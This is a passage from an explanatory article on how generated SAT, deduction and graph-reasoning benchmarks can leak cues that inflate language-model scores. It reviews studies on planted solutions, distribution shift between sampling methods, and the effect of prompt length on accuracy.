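| zChaff, exhaustive | 1,000–3,000 variables, densities 20–60 | 100 to 100,000 times fewer branches than 0-hidden | Almost as hard as 0-hidden |
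| Satz, exhaustive | 3,000 variables, densities 20–60 | About as hard as 0-hidden | About as hard as 0-hidden |
| Survey Propagation, which passes messages between clauses and variables | 10,000 variables, near and above the transition | Solved up to a density of about 5.6 | Solved up to about 4.8 |

Satz gained nothing from the single plant because it always tries "false" first when it branches, regardless of the signs. Achlioptas and colleagues expected it to behave like zChaff if it picked the more frequent sign. How much planting inflates a solver's measured ability therefore depends on the solver, and the same should be true of language models.

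WalkSAT's results also depended on its starting assignment. When it started with 75% of the variables matching one of the two solutions, the 2-hidden formulas became nearly as easy as the 1-hidden ones. The two biases cancel only near the midpoint between the two solutions, which is where a random assignment to 10,000 variables almost always falls.

Survey Propagation solved 2-hidden formulas above the transition, where ordinary formulas almost never have a solution, and the researchers could not explain why it succeeded there.

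### Traces in pairs and triples

Balancing the single literals leaves a bias in pairs. In each of the six allowed sign patterns, one or two of the three literals are true under the planted assignment. Any two literals from a clause therefore have opposite truth values in four of the six patterns, or 2/3. The share would be 1/2 in an ordinary random formula and 4/7 with a single planted assignment, so adding the complement strengthens the bias.

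A program can use this without knowing either solution. If a clause contains x₁ and ¬x₂, these literals have different truth values with probability two-thirds, in which case x₁ and x₂ have the same value. Each clause gives three such hints. A program can start from random guesses and repeatedly update each variable using the variables that share clauses with it, until the guesses settle near one of the two solutions.

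In *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013) give a general measure of how well a plant is hidden, called *distribution complexity*, or r. It is the size of the smallest group of literals in a clause whose truth values under the plant are not evenly distributed. A single naive plant has an r of 1, and a complementary pair has an r of 2. When r is at least 2, known algorithms need about n^(r/2) clauses to find the plant, ignoring logarithmic factors. Feldman and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound for statistical algorithms, which work from averages over clauses and include most standard methods.

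With three literals per clause, the best possible value is r = 3. To reach it, the generator keeps only clauses in which exactly one literal or all three are true under the plant, which leaves four sign patterns. Each literal is true in two of them, and any two literals take each combination of truth values once, so neither single literals nor pairs carry information about the plant. This is called *quiet planting*. A statistical algorithm then needs about n^1.5 clauses, far more than a large formula near the transition has.

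But every clause now has an odd number of true literals, which makes it a linear equation. Anyone who knows or guesses this can find the solution quickly with Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for systems of equations. Both Feldman's group and Ahmadi and colleagues recommend adding a little noise, which defeats this method. In 3-SAT, however, only the four patterns with an odd number of true literals can keep the planted solution valid and hide it in the statistics of both single literals and pairs. Any other clause either violates the planted solution, so that the formula may become UNSAT, or brings back some of the bias.

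Ahmadi and colleagues contribute a way to quietly plant several solutions at distances the evaluator chooses. They are concerned that solvers may exploit solutions that are too similar. The method needs longer clauses to hide several solutions well; with three literals per clause, it can hide only one at r = 3.

### Counting mentions in a graph

Graph problems can contain similar clues even when no one has planted a solution. A prompt usually describes a graph as a list of edges, so a node with many edges appears many times. In a random graph, such a node is more likely to have a path to any other given node, while a node that never appears in the list has no path to any other. A model could therefore answer "is there a path between these two nodes?" fairly well by counting how often each node appears.

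Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, tested this idea with two sets of 120 questions each, as part of NLGraph, a benchmark of eight kinds of generated graph problem. In the chain set, the graph consists of separate chains, and the question is about the two ends of one chain, which are connected even though each has only one edge. In the clique set, the graph consists of separate, densely linked groups, and the question is about nodes in two different groups. These nodes have many edges but no path between them.

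The table shows the percent accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (2022) with five kinds of prompt. The last column is the average accuracy on the two special sets.

| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains | Cliques | Both special sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 56.3 |
| Solved examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 | 59.2 |
| Examples with reasoning | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
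| Request to reason, no examples | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 | 72.5 |
| Examples with reasoning, majority of five answers | 82.7 | 44.2 | 83.3 | 63.8 |
| Average | 78.4 | 54.8 | 71.0 | 62.9 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model relied on spurious correlations, such as how often a node is mentioned. The results only partly support this. Every correct answer in the chain set is "connected" and every correct answer in the clique set is "not connected", so a bias toward one answer would raise one score and lower the other. That may be what happened when the prompt asked for reasoning without examples. Averaging the two sets removes this effect, since always giving the same answer scores 50%, but scores on four of the five prompts still drop by 18 to 24 points.

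A model that only counted mentions would score close to zero on both the cliques and the chains, and none of the prompts produced scores like that. With examples that included reasoning, accuracy on the cliques was nearly the same as on ordinary graphs, while accuracy on the chains halved. Chains also differ from random graphs in that getting from one end to the other can take many steps. A model that follows the edges but stops before reaching the end would also fail on chains and do well on cliques.

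Evidence of counting is clearer in networks trained on the task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs from the same generator, but they almost never got the whole graph right when it was made of two chains or two cliques of ten nodes each.

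To find out why, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer whose weights could be split into a part that follows edges and a part that uses only the number of edges at each node. They proved that a model with L layers can follow paths of up to 3^L edges, which is nine for two layers. Training graphs with longer paths strengthened the counting part, because the model could not get those answers by following edges. When they removed these graphs from the training data, an ordinary two-layer transformer learned to handle the two chains as well.

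The way a task presents its training examples can also create a shortcut. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied star-shaped graphs in which a model has to write out the one arm that ends at a given node. During training, the model sees the correct path so far, so only the first step requires a search, and it can find every later node by looking up a single edge. Models learned the lookup and chose the first step at random, but several small changes to the training or the task made the problem learnable.

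### Do newer models still have this weakness?

No one seems to have published a retest of the original chain and clique sets on newer models, but there are newer results for NLGraph's ordinary graphs. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 72.0% on connectivity, about the same as text-davinci-003 when given only the question.

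*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the hardest connectivity graphs and asked for the full path, which counting mentions cannot produce. GPT-4o scored 75% and DeepSeek V3 79%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini reached 96% and 99%. On these graphs, at least, the two reasoning models were finding paths. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

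However, these graphs require little search. They have at least 26 nodes but so many edges that, on average, fewer than two rounds of search are enough to find the right next step. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore generated harder graphs, including single chains of up to 1,536 steps. A chain has no branches, so the model only has to keep finding the next edge. Accuracy on chains was higher than on branching graphs but still fell quickly as the chains got longer.

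The researchers read R1's reasoning on some of the large branching graphs it got wrong. In 15 of 20 cases where it wrongly reported no path, it had overlooked an edge in the prompt. So long chains remained hard for models of that generation, but for a different reason than Wang and colleagues proposed.

### Writing the rule that reads the trace

The feature-only baseline for such a clue is the simplest rule that could use it. For planted formulas, the rule sets each variable to its more frequent sign and then makes a few repairs by local search. For graphs, it answers "connected" when both nodes appear more often than some cutoff.

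When formulas are very small, a random assignment is also worth including as a baseline. A planted formula with eight variables and 20 three-literal clauses has about 21 solutions on average among its 256 assignments, so a random guess succeeds about 8% of the time. The majority vote should do better.

It also helps to include instances on which the rule fails. *Hob-VL* (2026), a benchmark of visually grounded Boolean reasoning, contains "polarity traps" built around formulas like this one:

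(¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₅)

Here x₁ appears three times positively and twice negated, so a majority vote makes it true. The first two clauses then require x₂ to be both true and false. The formula is satisfied only when x₁ is false and x₃, x₄ and x₅ are true. The generator tries every assignment to confirm that the formula is satisfiable and that the majority value of x₁ rules out a solution. A model could score well on a test made up entirely of such formulas by following the opposite rule, so an evaluator should mix them with formulas on which the majority is right. Pairs of nearly identical formulas with opposite labels, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, also make sign counts a poor predictor of the label.

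A coding agent can help an evaluator who does not know which clue to look for. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol sample formulas from each of 189 benchmark families and asked it to write a solver for only that family. Each solver took about an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average. In 14% of the families, the new solver was at least 100 times faster than the best of four competition-winning solvers, even including the time to check its answers.

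For a family of random formulas with planted solutions, the agent wrote a solver that repeatedly combines information from signed pairs of variables, much like the method described above for complementary plants. Before testing any model on formulas from a new generator, an evaluator could have an agent write a solver for them. If that solver is much faster than a general one, its code may show which clues the generator left in the formulas.

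## Accuracy that disappears when the sampling method changes

If an evaluator suspects that a generator leaves clues in its instances but can't identify them, they can test the model on the same kind of problem from a second generator and see whether the score drops. A correct method works on instances from either generator, while a shortcut relies on statistics that the second may not reproduce.

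The change from one generator to the other is a *distribution shift*. Here the term means that the task and the correct answer to every instance stay the same, and only the chance of drawing each instance changes. Many researchers use it more broadly, for any difference between training and test data, including new tasks. Logic problems fit the narrower definition well because whether a formula is satisfiable doesn't depend on how it was generated.

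A model's accuracy is the probability that the generator draws an instance the model answers correctly. A model that solves only some instances can therefore score 95% with one generator and 57% with another, while a model that solves every instance scores 100% with both.

### A deduction task within BERT's reach

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, ran this test on SimpleLogic, the generated deduction problems mentioned earlier. Each problem consists of facts, if-then rules and a query, and the model has to decide whether the query follows. A small example:

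- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is shy.
- Rules: If kind and shy, then calm. If calm, then proud. If proud and tall, then rich.

The standard method, forward chaining, applies every rule whose conditions hold and repeats this until nothing new appears. The first round adds "calm" and the second adds "proud", so the query "proud" has a depth of two steps and its answer is True. The answer for "rich" is False, because "rich" requires "tall" and nothing establishes "tall".

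The real problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four rules per adjective, one to three conditions per rule, and depths from 0 to 6. The rules are Horn clauses, the easy class discussed earlier, so forward chaining answers every query without trial and error.

The model was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It reads the whole problem once and outputs True or False without writing any steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers and the right weights can solve every SimpleLogic problem of depth n − 2 or less. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer does one round of forward chaining. They built such a network with BERT's usual 12 layers, and it solved every problem up to depth 10. So if a trained BERT fails at depth 6, the network is still large and deep enough to solve the problem. The proof does not show that training will find the right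 weights.

### Two ways to draw the same problems

Drawing uniformly from all SimpleLogic problems would be useless, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The researchers used two other methods:

- *Rule-priority* sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, fills them in at random, picks a query, and computes the answer by forward chaining.
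- *Label-priority* sampling first decides at random which adjectives are true and which are false, and then draws facts and rules that agree with this choice. It is a close relative of planting a solution.

Either method can produce any problem in the space. For each method, the researchers drew 80,000 problems at every depth, 560,000 in all, and trained a BERT on most of them. They trained another BERT on a mixture of the two sets and tested it on a variant of label-priority sampling that tends to give a query more alternative proofs. The table shows percent accuracy by depth.

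| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
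| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Each model was nearly perfect on new problems from its own generator. On problems from the other generator, the rule-priority model's accuracy fell to 57.3% at depth 6, and the label-priority model scored only 66.9% even at depth 1. Training on both methods corrected both drops, but accuracy fell again on the variant.

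Zhang, Li and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned to reason. It certainly had not learned forward chaining for the whole problem space, since that would have given the same accuracy everywhere. But the rule-priority model was at least 99.3% accurate up to depth 2 on problems from a generator it had never seen, so it may have learned a few rounds of forward chaining and used cues for the rest. The researchers counter that the model never quite reached 100%, even on shallow problems from its own generator.

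The label-priority model's accuracy on rule-priority problems was lowest at depth 2 and then rose. A model that could only manage a few steps should get steadily worse with depth, so this model more likely relied on a cue that happens to suit the deeper problems better.

### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

The number of rules is one such cue, because adding a rule can't destroy an existing proof of a query but may complete a new one. As a generator adds random rules to a fixed set of facts, the chance that the query follows can therefore only go up. Clause count is a similar cue in random SAT, where adding clauses can only lower the chance that the formula is satisfiable.

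In the rule-priority set, the answer is True for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. More facts also make True more likely, while longer rules make it less likely because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

A generator could break this pattern, for example by padding the False problems with rules that can never apply. Otherwise, the pattern will appear in almost any set. Zhang, Li and colleagues found it in rule-priority, label-priority and uniform samples, but with a different curve in each. A model that has learned from one generator how many rules usually mean True will therefore misjudge problems from another.

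### What it costs to remove a cue

To test whether BERT used the rule count, the researchers built a rebalanced rule-priority set in which half the problems at each rule count are True. To keep the original total and mix of sizes, they had to generate many more problems and then discard most of them. Simply discarding surplus problems with the more common answer from the original set would have left only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules but nearly all of those with 38, so the set would have had few large problems.

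If a share p of the problems at some rule count has the more common answer, balancing keeps all the problems with the other answer and an equal number with the common one, which is 2(1 − p) of the total. The generator must therefore produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as the set needs, or about 6.8 times as many when p = 0.927. Balancing every rule count up to 80, which covered 90% of the problems, required generating 5.6 million problems, ten times the original number, and took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. Going up to 110 rules would have required more than 100 times the original number.

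At depth 6, the accuracies were:

| Trained on | Rule-priority | Rebalanced | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Rebalanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points on the rebalanced problems, which Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute entirely to its use of the rule count. Some of the loss may be because the rebalanced problems are slightly harder, since the model trained on them also scored 2.6 points lower on them than on the ordinary ones. Training on rebalanced problems raised accuracy on label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is better evidence that the rule count had interfered with learning. But removing this cue closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original model's scores on the two generators.

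Removing several cues at once requires many more problems, because together the cues predict the answer better. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, and balancing True and False takes 5.5 times as many problems. If the average rule length must also fall in a narrow range, 97.5% are True and the factor rises to 20.0. If there must also be exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and the factor is 55.6. These factors are minimums, since each comes from a single combination of values and other combinations may be more lopsided. The researchers concluded that it is impossible to remove all such cues from a training set.

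A test set takes much less computation. An evaluator who wants 500 problems and has to generate 56 times as many needs about 28,000, which would have taken that computer about six minutes. Knowing which cues to remove is still difficult.

### Sampling only easy problems, or only hard ones

A generator can also mislead by rarely producing the instances that would expose a weak method. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2022) examined RuleTaker, an earlier set of deduction problems in English. RuleTaker's rule language can express NP-complete problems, but a conventional solver run on its instances had a median of zero conflicts and needed a median of zero guesses.

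Researchers generated harder problems by sampling random 3-SAT formulas near the point where about half are satisfiable, then translating each clause into English, such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". They also used this method to make a hard version of RuleTaker with only five to seven variables. After training on ordinary RuleTaker problems, T5 scored 97.5% on problems of that kind but 57.7% on the hard ones, where always giving the more common answer would score 50%.

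This result is weaker evidence against the model than the SimpleLogic result. Both SimpleLogic generators covered the same depths, but the hard RuleTaker problems often require making an assumption and later withdrawing it, which the training problems almost never did. T5 may have learned the easy part of the task properly but had almost no examples of the rest. The result does refute the claim that 97.5% accuracy on RuleTaker measures reasoning with such rules in general.

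The choice of sampling also affected how well models learned. Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on ten-variable problems chosen in three ways and tested it on easy and hard problems of five to ten variables:

| Training problems | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| From the easy extremes | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| From the whole range ("naive") | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| Near the 50% point | 92.4 | 86.4 |

Naive sampling was hardly better than deliberately choosing easy problems, and training on hard problems gave the best results even on the easy test. The researchers favoured the 50% point partly because it makes guessing from superficial patterns difficult, but Xu and colleagues showed with their classifiers that some of those patterns remain there.

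Training only on hard problems can also produce a model that fails on easy ones. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a hierarchical reasoning model, a network that solves a puzzle by repeatedly updating an internal state. It is not a language model. After training on variations of 1,000 extremely difficult Sudokus, it solved 55.0% of new ones of the same kind. But it could fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, and on nearly complete puzzles it kept a correct solution only about 75% of the time.

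Difficulty can't explain this failure, since anyone can fill in the last cell by looking along its row. Ren and Liu attribute the failure to the model never having had to leave an almost finished grid alone. After they added a copy of each training puzzle with some of the hidden digits filled in, the failures on simple puzzles disappeared and accuracy on the hard ones rose to 59.9%.

### Networks that passed the test

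Some networks do keep their accuracy when the generator changes. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, trained small transformers of 70 and 160 million parameters on 3-SAT. These networks learned from a solver's written steps (assuming a value, deducing what follows, and backtracking after a conflict), whereas BERT had learned only from final answers. At test time, they wrote out such steps before answering.

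The researchers used three generators. One drew clauses at random, another used certain variables and signs more often, and a third produced pairs of formulas that differ in one literal but have opposite labels. All three kept the clause density between 4.1 and 4.4, and each training set had 500,000 formulas with balanced labels. The researchers trained two networks per generator, one on formulas of 6 to 10 variables and the other on formulas of 11 to 15. Every network's verdicts were at least 99.1% accurate on formulas from all three generators that were the same sizes as its training formulas.

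A program also checked every written step. In the worst combination of generators, all the steps were valid in 86.1% of the answers, so some correct verdicts followed a faulty derivation. But most of the derivations were valid, and a simple count can't easily explain the score on the matched pairs.

The written steps may explain the difference from BERT, but Pan and colleagues' generators may also be more alike than the two for SimpleLogic, since they share a narrow range of densities. Training the same networks on the same formulas with only the verdicts, and no written steps, would separate these explanations.

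However, accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than the network had trained on. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if no verdict appeared before the text limit, so the drop may partly reflect answers that ran too long. Still, a network's accuracy can depend very little on the sampling method but a good deal on problem size, so testing for one kind of dependence gives little evidence about the other.

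### The "mirage" experiments

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, are much more pessimistic about written steps, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. They argue that it imitates patterns from training and breaks down as test problems differ more from those patterns. To control the training data completely, they invented a task with strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model receives a string and a sequence of operations, and writes the intermediate string and the answer.

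They trained networks of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch and changed the problems in three ways:

- **Task.** After training on every pair of operations except "move, then move again", a model completed only 0.01% of the problems with that pair, against 100% for the pairs it knew.
- **Length.** After training only on four-letter strings, a model scored 100% on four letters and 0% on three or five. Given five letters, it tended to answer with four.
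- **Format.** Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question lowered accuracy, and more changes lowered it further.

Few of these tests are distribution shifts in the narrow sense. The most extreme task tests use an operation that never occurred in training, so no learner could work out what its symbol means. Deleting an operation from a question changes the correct answer. Even the length test differs from SimpleLogic, where both generators covered every size, because the rule "always write four letters" fits all the training data.

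The missing pair of operations is the fairest test because the model had practised both operations in other pairs, yet it still failed. However, a model began to learn the new kind of problem when such problems made up only about 0.015% of the examples in further training.

The paper also contains a theorem about how much worse a model can do on a new distribution. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + 2B·Δ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

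Here B is the largest possible error on one example, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of examples. The proof treats the model as fixed before the training examples were drawn, so the bound properly applies to error on fresh examples from the training distribution.

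More importantly, the theorem gives only an upper limit. A model that has learned the correct rule makes no errors, however large Δ is. When training contains only four-letter strings and the test only five-letter ones, Δ is 1 and the theorem doesn't rule out any amount of error. So the evidence for the paper's thesis has to come from the experiments.

Zhao and colleagues also tested large language models, because results from small networks trained on letter puzzles may not apply to models already trained on a great deal of text about letters, ciphers and lists. They further trained LLaMA3-8B (2024) and Qwen3-14B (2025) on the same task, and both then scored 100% on familiar problems. On new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both scored 0% on one-step problems and close to 0% on three-step problems.

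So larger size and broad earlier training did not protect a model from becoming narrow. But the further training ran for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples, about three million in all, and every example rewarded the narrow habit. It is still unclear how the models would have done if the prompt had explained the two operations in plain words and asked for three steps, which is closer to how people use them and how evaluators usually test them. The researchers also note that nobody outside the companies knows what commercial models trained on, so outsiders can't measure how far a test question lies from that training data.

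### Reasoning models on a second generator

For the same reason, no outsider can repeat the SimpleLogic experiment on a commercial reasoning model, but an outsider can give the model two sets of problems for the same task, each sampled differently. Rameshkumar and colleagues did this with path-finding. The first set was NLGraph's shallow random graphs, on which DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini were almost always right.

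The second set came from their own generator, which controls the lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to choose the right first step. They varied it from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches leaving the starting node. As the lookahead grew, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and went to zero. The drop came at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches, and at larger ones for the reasoning models than for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's larger o3, from April 2025, found 10% of the paths at lookaheads of 300 and 512 with two branches, and none with more branches.

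The near-perfect NLGraph scores thus depended on the shallow graphs that its generator produces. Deep graphs also require more steps and much longer prompts, so the collapse in accuracy does not show that the models relied on a shortcut. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

One smaller result comes closer to a pure change of sampling. On single chains, accuracy otherwise fell as the chains grew, but all the models became nearly perfect when the prompt listed the edges in path order. Only the order of the list changed, while the graph, question and prompt length stayed the same. A generator that lists edges as it creates them could produce this order by accident, and its users would conclude that models can follow paths of any length.

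The right test distribution depends on what the score is for. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in several real networks and found that, in a large knowledge graph based on Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. The reasoning models' accuracy dropped at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, so most questions about that graph would fall below the point where accuracy drops.

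### Training on generated puzzles

A score is harder to interpret when the model has been trained on generated puzzles. Stojanovski and colleagues built their library for this kind of training, in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces whatever led to a correct one. They used it to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, and then tested the model on categories of puzzle that were not in its training.

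Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic puzzles raised its graph score from 19.8% to 28.9%. Some scores fell slightly. The model lost about two points on ARC puzzles, where the task is to find the rule behind a pattern of coloured cells, after training on either algebra or games.

Stojanovski and colleagues see this as evidence that reasoning skills carry over between subjects, but some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Their training gave a separate reward for correct formatting, and they attribute the steep early rise in reward partly to it. The reported scores count only correct answers, but a grading program has to find an answer before it can mark it correct. The starting score of 0.8% may therefore understate the model's ability in geometry.

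Their results on outside benchmarks fit either explanation. After training on generated mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B improved by 9.7 points on MATH (competition problems), but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. On GSM8K (school word problems), both gained 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. The MATH prompts contained no solved examples, while the GSM8K prompts contained eight, which would already have shown a model how to present its answers. GSM8K also left less room to improve, since both models started above 76%.

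These results concern transfer between tasks, so they don't show whether the trained skills would hold up if the same task were sampled differently. They do show how extra training can distort a comparison. Someone who tested the original Qwen2.5-3B and the further-trained version on generated algebra would find a gap of 29 points and might attribute it to a better model, when the second version had only been trained on related puzzles graded the same way. Counting the answers the grader could parse before and after the extra training would show how much of such a gap comes from answer formatting.

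### How to use a second generator as a control

The comparison is most informative when both generators can produce every instance in the range and the two test sets match in size, label mix and difficulty (measured, for example, by solver conflicts). If accuracy still drops, the model has no method that works reliably across the range. The drop is not enough to identify the cue behind it, and the model may still solve part of the range correctly, as BERT perhaps did on shallow problems.

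If the sets don't match, the drop may have a duller cause, such as a different label mix, longer prompts or harder instances.

Even when accuracy does not drop, both sets may contain the same cue. A high rule count favours True under all three ways of sampling SimpleLogic, so even a crude heuristic based on it would keep some of its advantage when the sampling method changes. The BERT model trained on data from both generators passed both tests but failed on a slight variation of one of them.

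An evaluator can check for shared cues by training a feature-only classifier on problems from the first generator and scoring it on problems from the second. Xu and colleagues' forest passed a similar test across formula sizes without searching for an assignment. If a simple classifier transfers as well as the language model does, the model's success is not evidence that it searches.

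## Long prompts and hard problems rise together

A classifier that counts literals handles 500 clauses as reliably as five, but a language model has to read every clause and keep track of it while it works. When the model's accuracy falls as the formulas grow, the longer prompt may contribute as much to the drop as the harder search.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the difficulty of a SAT instance by its numbers of variables and clauses, and notes that if each of m clauses is satisfied independently with probability p, all of them are satisfied with probability p^m. The same arithmetic applies to reading. A model that reads and uses each clause correctly 99% of the time handles 20 clauses without error in 82% of cases, 50 clauses in 61%, and 320 clauses in 4%. This calculation doesn't involve search, yet it produces the kind of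 steep decline that evaluators often take for a limit on reasoning.

### A benchmark with clause count as its difficulty setting

*SATBench* sets difficulty by the number of clauses. Each of its 2,100 puzzles starts from a CNF formula. GPT-4o writes a story for the formula, gives each variable a meaning in that story, and turns every clause into a condition. In a story about three musicians choosing between jazz and rock, for example, a variable might mean "Bob performs in jazz". The tested model must determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. Easy puzzles have 4 to 19 clauses, medium ones 20 to 30 and hard ones 31 to 50. The table shows percent accuracy for three models from 2024 and 2025 and the average of all 22 models.

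| Model | SAT: easy | SAT: medium | SAT: hard | UNSAT: easy | UNSAT: medium | UNSAT: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 54.3 | 27.1 | 18.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.8 | 87.6 | 71.4 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 83.6 |
| o4-mini | 97.0 | 97.1 | 91.1 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Average | 82.4 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 70.1 | 45.6 | 39.3 |

The researchers conclude from the falling accuracy that the number of clauses controls difficulty effectively, but adding clauses also makes a puzzle longer. An average puzzle has 20.6 clauses and 555 words, or about 27 words per clause, so a puzzle with 50 clauses probably has well over 1,000 words.

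It is less clear how much search the extra clauses add. The formulas have 35.8 variables on average, more than their average number of clauses, and uniform random 3-SAT is almost always satisfiable with so few clauses per variable. The contradictions in the UNSAT puzzles must therefore come from something else, probably shorter clauses. In the paper's example, two one-literal clauses fix two variables, and the remaining two clauses then require a third variable to be both true and false. A solver finds that contradiction without guessing. If many of the puzzles are like this, a longer one mostly gives the model more conditions to look through.

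The abstract of the published version of *SATBench* lists SAT bias and "condition omission" among the models' systematic errors. The two are hard to tell apart, because overlooking a condition can lead to a false SAT but never to a false UNSAT. A model that searches perfectly but occasionally skips a condition will therefore give wrong verdicts only on UNSAT puzzles. Its verdicts on SAT puzzles will still be right, though the assignment it finds may break the skipped condition.

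Some of the scores fit this description. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, gave the right verdict on 83.0% of SAT puzzles, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted its reasoning on only 46.1%. On UNSAT puzzles the two figures were much closer, at 66.4% and 61.1%. A model that guesses SAT would show a similar gap on the SAT puzzles. However, the judge sometimes failed to extract the whole assignment and rejected sound reasoning as a result, so the 46.1% may be somewhat low.

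In GPT-4o's row, UNSAT accuracy fell from 54.3% to 18.9% as the number of clauses rose. This is evidence against one possible effect of length, that the model takes a long puzzle as a sign of UNSAT, because that should make UNSAT accuracy rise with the number of clauses.

### How many tokens a formula takes

DIMACS formulas use fewer tokens per clause than stories do, but researchers usually make them larger. In a formula with 75 variables and 320 clauses, which is close to the 50% point for that size, a typical line is "12 -45 7 0". Some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) keep numbers of up to three digits whole. On each line, they use three tokens for the variables, two for the gaps between them (which absorb any minus sign), half a token on average for a minus sign at the start, two for the space and the closing zero, and one for the line break. That makes 8.5 tokens per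 clause and about 2,700 for the formula. A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits needs about 3,600.

By the same estimate, the 75-variable formulas in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment would grow from about 2,200 tokens at a density of 3.5 to about 3,500 at 5.5. They chose 75 variables partly to stay within prompt limits. In their second experiment, going from 5 to 140 variables at a density of 4 lengthens the formula 28-fold, from about 170 tokens to about 4,800.

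### Padding a problem without changing it

An evaluator can test the effect of length alone by adding irrelevant text to an otherwise unchanged problem. Several earlier studies used this design, including *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024). Du, Tian and colleagues took it furthest in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) by removing, one at a time, the other reasons padding might hurt performance.

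They used school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming tasks (HumanEval) and an invented task in which the prompt gives the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. They put the information at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. The first filler was essays by Paul Graham. Separately, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. When MMLU problems were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly, as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

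Essays can distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell by at least 7% at 30,000 spaces for both Llama and Mistral-7B-v0.3, another small model from 2024. They then masked the filler, so the network did not use it at all when processing the information and the question. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change in percentage points with 3,750 and 30,000 masked tokens.

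| Task | Llama, no filler | 3,750 | 30,000 | Mistral, no filler | 3,750 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
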